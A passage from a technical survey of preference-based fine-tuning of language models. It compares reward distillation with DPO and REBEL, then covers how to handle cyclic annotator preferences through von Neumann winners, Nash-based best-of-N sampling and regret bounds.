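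The design half of the first batch makes the estimate reasonably accurate for all responses, so the resulting policy covers the target well. The policy half of the second batch then makes the estimate accurate for the responses that the target returns. For d features, each round needs on the order of d·R²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on C, and with d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.1 it is 25,000. The error is averaged over the target policy's responses, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

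This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound on draws. Their learner sees a response's features only after drawing it, while the learner here can look up the features of any response and submit it for labelling. For free text, nobody can list all the responses, let alone compute a design over them for every prompt. Kim and colleagues didn't include the sampler in their experiments.

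### Reward differences against binary labels

The same analysis allows a direct comparison between DPO, which uses only the label of which response won, and reward distillation. In reward distillation, the learner still draws pairs from the current policy, but a reward model r̃ provides the difference in reward for each pair, and the learner fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to these differences.

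For general classes of reward functions, and once batches pass a similar coverage threshold, Kim and colleagues bound the average error in the implicit reward after K rounds. The bound shrinks exponentially in K down to a floor:

| Feedback | Floor for batch size n | Pairs per batch needed to cut the floor tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differences | 1/n, or the error of r̃ if that is larger | 10 times as many |
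| Binary labels | 1/√n | 100 times as many |

With the three programs, two exact reward differences determine both gaps, while a learner using labels would have to average out the annotators' noise. The faster rate comes from this lack of noise, since a learner that reads noisy numerical rewards also has an error of order 1/√n, as in the section on reward values. Distillation can't correct errors in r̃.

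How the learner regularizes also matters. REBEL, an existing distillation method, penalizes departures from the previous round's policy instead of π_ref. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̃/β), so after K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(K·r̃/β). For the three programs, five exact rounds at β = 0.5 would produce the optimal policy for β = 0.1, which almost always returns program c. Kim and colleagues propose either keeping π_ref as the reference or subtracting the implicit reward the policy has already learned.

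The experiments apply these methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with ArmoRM as the reward model. In the table, preference distillation uses the win probability implied by r̃ as a soft label and keeps π_ref as the reference. Calibrated REBEL subtracts the reward already learned. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the original model scored 32.0.

| Method | Online, round 1 | Online, last round | Offline, same number of passes |
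|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.8 | 45.4 (round 3) | 41.3 |
| Preference distillation | 37.9 | 44.0 (round 3) | 36.5 |
| REBEL | 40.8 | 42.9 (round 5) | 33.9 |
| Calibrated REBEL | 39.0 | 44.1 (round 5) | not reported |

Every online method beat its offline version. REBEL peaked at 43.8 in round 3 and then declined slightly, as expected from the compounding argument, while the calibrated version kept improving. But REBEL's regularization strength also changed between rounds, and the differences are about one point.

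Distillation showed no clear advantage over binary labels. DPO scored higher on the length-controlled score, and preference distillation on the ordinary win rate, by 44.1 to 43.5. The reported scores don't include variation between runs. The same reward model supplied the feedback for both methods, so its errors limit both and could hide faster learning.

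## Preferences that no reward function explains

The guarantees so far assume that a true reward r* exists and, for pairwise labels, usually that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. But suppose replies A, B and C to a request for travel advice differ in accuracy, tone and length, and annotators focus on a different quality in each comparison. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time.

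Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win rate means a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The three gaps must sum to zero around the loop, but here they sum to 2.54.

"The best of N" therefore has no fixed meaning. In a batch with only A and B, A is better, but in a batch with all three, every candidate loses to another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs best-of-N with a pairwise model by shuffling the candidates and comparing the current winner with each new candidate in turn. Given one copy each of A, B and C, and a model that always picks the majority's choice, the last candidate in the order wins, because whichever reply wins the first comparison loses to the remaining one. Repeated labels can correct errors in a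 noisy tournament, but they don't help here because every comparison already matches the majority's preference.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, some reward function orders every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

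### What a reward model learns from a cycle

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to the cycle still produces scores, but the ranking depends on which pairs the annotators labelled. With unlimited labels in fixed proportions, the best fits are:

| Labels on A–B | Labels on B–C | Labels on C–A | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | All tied |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | A, then C, then B |
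| 25% | 50% | 25% | B, then A, then C |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | C, then B, then A |
| 50% | 50% | none | A, then B, then C |

In the last row, the reward model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, while the true figure is 30%.

If π_ref returns A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time, pairs drawn from π_ref give the proportions in the second row. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimal policy for the fitted rewards returns A 88% of the time, and C beats this policy in 67% of comparisons. If the learner draws its next batch from this policy, about 70% of the pairs with two different replies compare A with C. A reward model fitted to that batch alone ranks C first.

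### A policy that no other policy beats

Without a reward to maximize, the learner needs another goal. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. A von Neumann winner is a policy π with P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′. If two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose a von Neumann winner, meaning neither can gain by switching. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to randomize.

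For the cycle, the equilibrium policy returns each reply a third of the time. Any reply wins (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5 of its comparisons against this policy. If annotators preferred A to B 90% of the time instead of 70%, the equilibrium policy would return C half the time and A and B a quarter each. C is returned more often because it beats A, and A is now a stronger choice against B.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent can have against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. A policy that always returns A has a gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero.

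Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium returns a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to every other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the response with the highest reward. Randomization offers limited protection for minority preferences, though Liu and colleagues see it as a way to preserve them. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium always returns that response, whatever the other 49% want.

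### Why an optimizer isn't enough

When a reward function exists, the Preference-to-Reward Interface can turn labels into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When preferences are cyclic, no such function exists, and the value of a reply depends on the reply it is compared with. For example, suppose reply A is preferred to B 70% of the time but to C only 30% of the time, and B is usually preferred to C. An optimizer that always chose the best reply to its previous choice would go from A to C to B and back to A, and never settle.

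Wang and colleagues instead run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. Each copy proposes a response, and an annotator compares the responses. The first copy receives the label y (1 if its response won, 0 if it lost) as its reward, and the second receives 1 − y.

The algorithm must have low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards, because each copy's rewards change as the other learns. If its regret after T rounds is at most b·T^(1−c), for constants b and c, then (4b/ε)^(1/c) rounds are enough to find a policy with a duality gap of at most ε. For regret proportional to √T, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε². The learner never converts win probabilities into reward gaps, so this bound has no factor for the flat part of the sigmoid.

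This version of the reduction requires preferences to depend only on the final state. A finished text can count as a final state, but the bound for finite problems grows with the square of the number of states, which is enormous for text. For preferences over whole sequences of actions, the paper adapts an optimistic algorithm for games. It leaves open whether a standard single-player algorithm could find a von Neumann winner.

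### Regret to the Nash policy and to a best response

Regret to the Nash policy measures how far the learner's win rate against that fixed opponent falls below one half. Regret to a best response uses the opponent that does best against the learner's current policy, so the opponent can change every round.

Regret to the Nash policy and regret to a best response can differ greatly. In the cycle, a learner that always returns A wins half its comparisons with the Nash policy, so its regret to that policy is zero in every round. Its regret to a best response is 0.2 per round, because it wins only 30% of its comparisons with C. Low regret to the Nash policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner's policy is hard to beat.

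Some papers define Nash regret using the opponent the learner faced. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that this version can be negative when the opponent plays badly.

### Online learning with a KL penalty

Wu and colleagues extend greedy sampling to general preferences by using a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is its win rate against the other, minus β times its own KL divergence from π_ref, plus β times the other policy's KL divergence from π_ref. The learner collects labels as before, but fits a pairwise preference model instead of a reward model and solves the game under that model to get its next policy.

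If π_ref returns A, B and C 40%, 40% and 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the equilibrium returns them about 43%, 30% and 27% of the time. The penalty makes this equilibrium differ from the von Neumann winner, and C beats it 53% of the time. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) therefore defines separate duality gaps for the original and regularized games.

They measure regret to a best response in the regularized game. Over T rounds, their bound is of order

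exp(1/β)·d·log(|𝒫|T/δ),

where 𝒫 is the class of preference models and d is its eluder dimension. An earlier result implied regret of order √T. The bounded-ratio argument still works because the equilibrium multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by an exponential of its win rate, which lies between 0 and 1.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, reduce the dependence on β by assuming more structure. They give each response a feature vector φ(y) of length d and set

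P(y ≻ y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′)),

where μ is a known increasing curve such as the sigmoid. The unknown matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, so every response ties with itself. Two features are enough to represent the cycle. If we place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, a suitable Θ makes each beat the next 70% of the time.

They also use regret to a best response, and prove that each round's regret is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ, divided by β. The proof applies to any strongly convex penalty, whereas earlier proofs relied on the closed form that KL gives. For greedy sampling with the sigmoid, total regret is at most of order

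d⁴·(log T)²/(β·C_min) or d²·√(T/C_min), whichever is smaller,

ignoring constants and, in the second bound, a logarithm. C_min measures how much the features vary, in their least variable direction, under an exploratory policy that supplies the second response.

The improvement over the exponential bound is large at small β. Lee and colleagues calculate that the earlier guarantee has a factor of exp(9/β) for their model, which is about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. Their own factor is a million when d = 10 and C_min = 0.1. However, they assume that the learner already has a policy that covers every feature direction, which removes much of the exploration problem.

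For large d, they also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. If Θ has rank at most 2r, the learner's regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², which depends on d only through C_min and a logarithm. Both of their algorithms, like the one for general preferences, assume access to an exact solver for the regularized game.

### Best-of-N with a pairwise preference model

A pairwise preference model P̂ estimates the probability that one response beats another. Best-of-N sampling can use P̂ to compare all N candidates with each other and return the one with the highest average win probability. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses a version for pools of items that needs fewer comparisons. It compares each item with a few random others, discards items that win less than half the time, repeats until few remain, and then compares all the remaining items with each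 other.

The average win probability estimates s(y) = P(y ≻ π_ref), the chance that y beats a fresh draw from π_ref. This gives each response a single score, even when preferences are cyclic. If π_ref produces A, B and C with probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%, their scores are 0.54, 0.46 and 0.50, so the method returns A when N is large. A policy's win rate against π_ref is its average s, so always returning A maximizes it, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

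If the learner estimates s by averaging P̂ over many separate draws from π_ref, the squared error of the estimate is at most that of P̂, apart from sampling error. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism therefore hold with s in place of r* and R_max = 1. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that pairwise data can also identify best-of-N's win rate against a reference policy without the Bradley–Terry model, if the data cover the relevant pairs.

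The candidate with the highest average win rate can also lose narrowly to another candidate. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. In a batch with one of each, B has the highest average win rate, 0.74, even though A beats every other candidate more often than not.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) aim for the equilibrium in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. Their Best-of-Nash method draws N candidates, queries P̂ for every pair, solves the game among the candidates by linear programming, and samples a reply from the solution. For the cycle, if P̂ is accurate and the batch includes all three replies, the method returns each one a third of the time, regardless of how many copies of each are in the batch.

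They measure the error ε of P̂ as the root-mean-square difference from the true preference probability over pairs from π_ref. For a given prompt, the duality gap is at most

3·ε·C_uni, provided that N ≥ 4·log(2/ε)·C_uni.

C_uni is the largest average coverage of any policy, which equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With three equally likely replies and ε = 0.01, 64 draws guarantee a gap of at most 0.09. If the rarest response has probability 1/20,000, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 1/60,000 and N exceeds 930,000. That many draws would require over 400 billion pairwise comparisons, so the guarantee is of little use for free text.

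A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on ε·C_uni by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With a reward model, the corresponding rate is √C·ε_RM, where C is the coverage of one comparator. General preferences are harder because an error can be confined to a single pair. Among 100 equally likely responses, misjudging one pair by 0.2 makes ε only 0.003, but that pair may determine which response is unbeaten. An error in one response's reward is easier to detect because it affects every pair that contains the response.

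Hosseini and colleagues also propose a faster solver, Nash Mirror Descent. It repeatedly increases the probability of candidates that do well against the current mixture, then averages the mixtures. Its bound is 5·ε·C_uni, but it still queries every pair.

Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent were tested on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with 64 candidates per prompt. A language-model judge compared the outputs with reference answers. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on TLDR summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Nash Mirror Descent scored within about two points of Best-of-Nash. These tests don't measure the duality gap, because each output was compared with one fixed answer, and a score such as s is enough to beat a fixed opponent.

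### How good an approximation is a reward model?

The case against reward models depends on how often strong cycles occur. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, with all mixtures equally likely, and about 6% produced a cycle. Real annotators' rankings may not be distributed this way.

They also prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem covers panels of at least three annotators whose rankings follow the Luce model, which fills each place in a ranking by drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. But under that model, the whole population's preference probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. Unless the weights are equal, the cycles come from the panel's small size, and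 enough annotators would remove them.

Other evidence is indirect:

- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model on cycles built from UltraFeedback ratings by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The four datasets contain 216 to 363 examples each, but they don't show how often annotators produce cycles themselves.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark when measures such as accuracy and running time "vote" on which model is better. One cycle among all the combinations of models and measures is enough for a subject to count.
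- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in language models' judgements may come from mixing several consistent rankings. This matters for automated judges, but doesn't give a rate for human labels.

Pooling labels from annotators who each rank responses consistently can produce a preference cycle, but only a moderately strong one. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three win rates average at most 2/3. If all three win rates are 70%, some annotators must have inconsistent preferences themselves.

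Weak cycles do little harm. If each preference in the cycle were 52% instead of 70%, a policy that always returned A would lose to its strongest opponent only 52% of the time. A reward model can incur this loss, but it needs N scores instead of about N²/2 comparisons, and its guarantees require coverage of one comparator instead of every response. A reward model is therefore a reasonable default where one criterion dominates, such as correctness in mathematics.

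For tasks with competing criteria, a developer can check for strong cycles by collecting repeated labels on a sample of triples. With a hundred independent labels per pair, the standard error on a 70% win rate is about five percentage points. That is enough to detect the cycle in the example, but not one made of 52% preferences.
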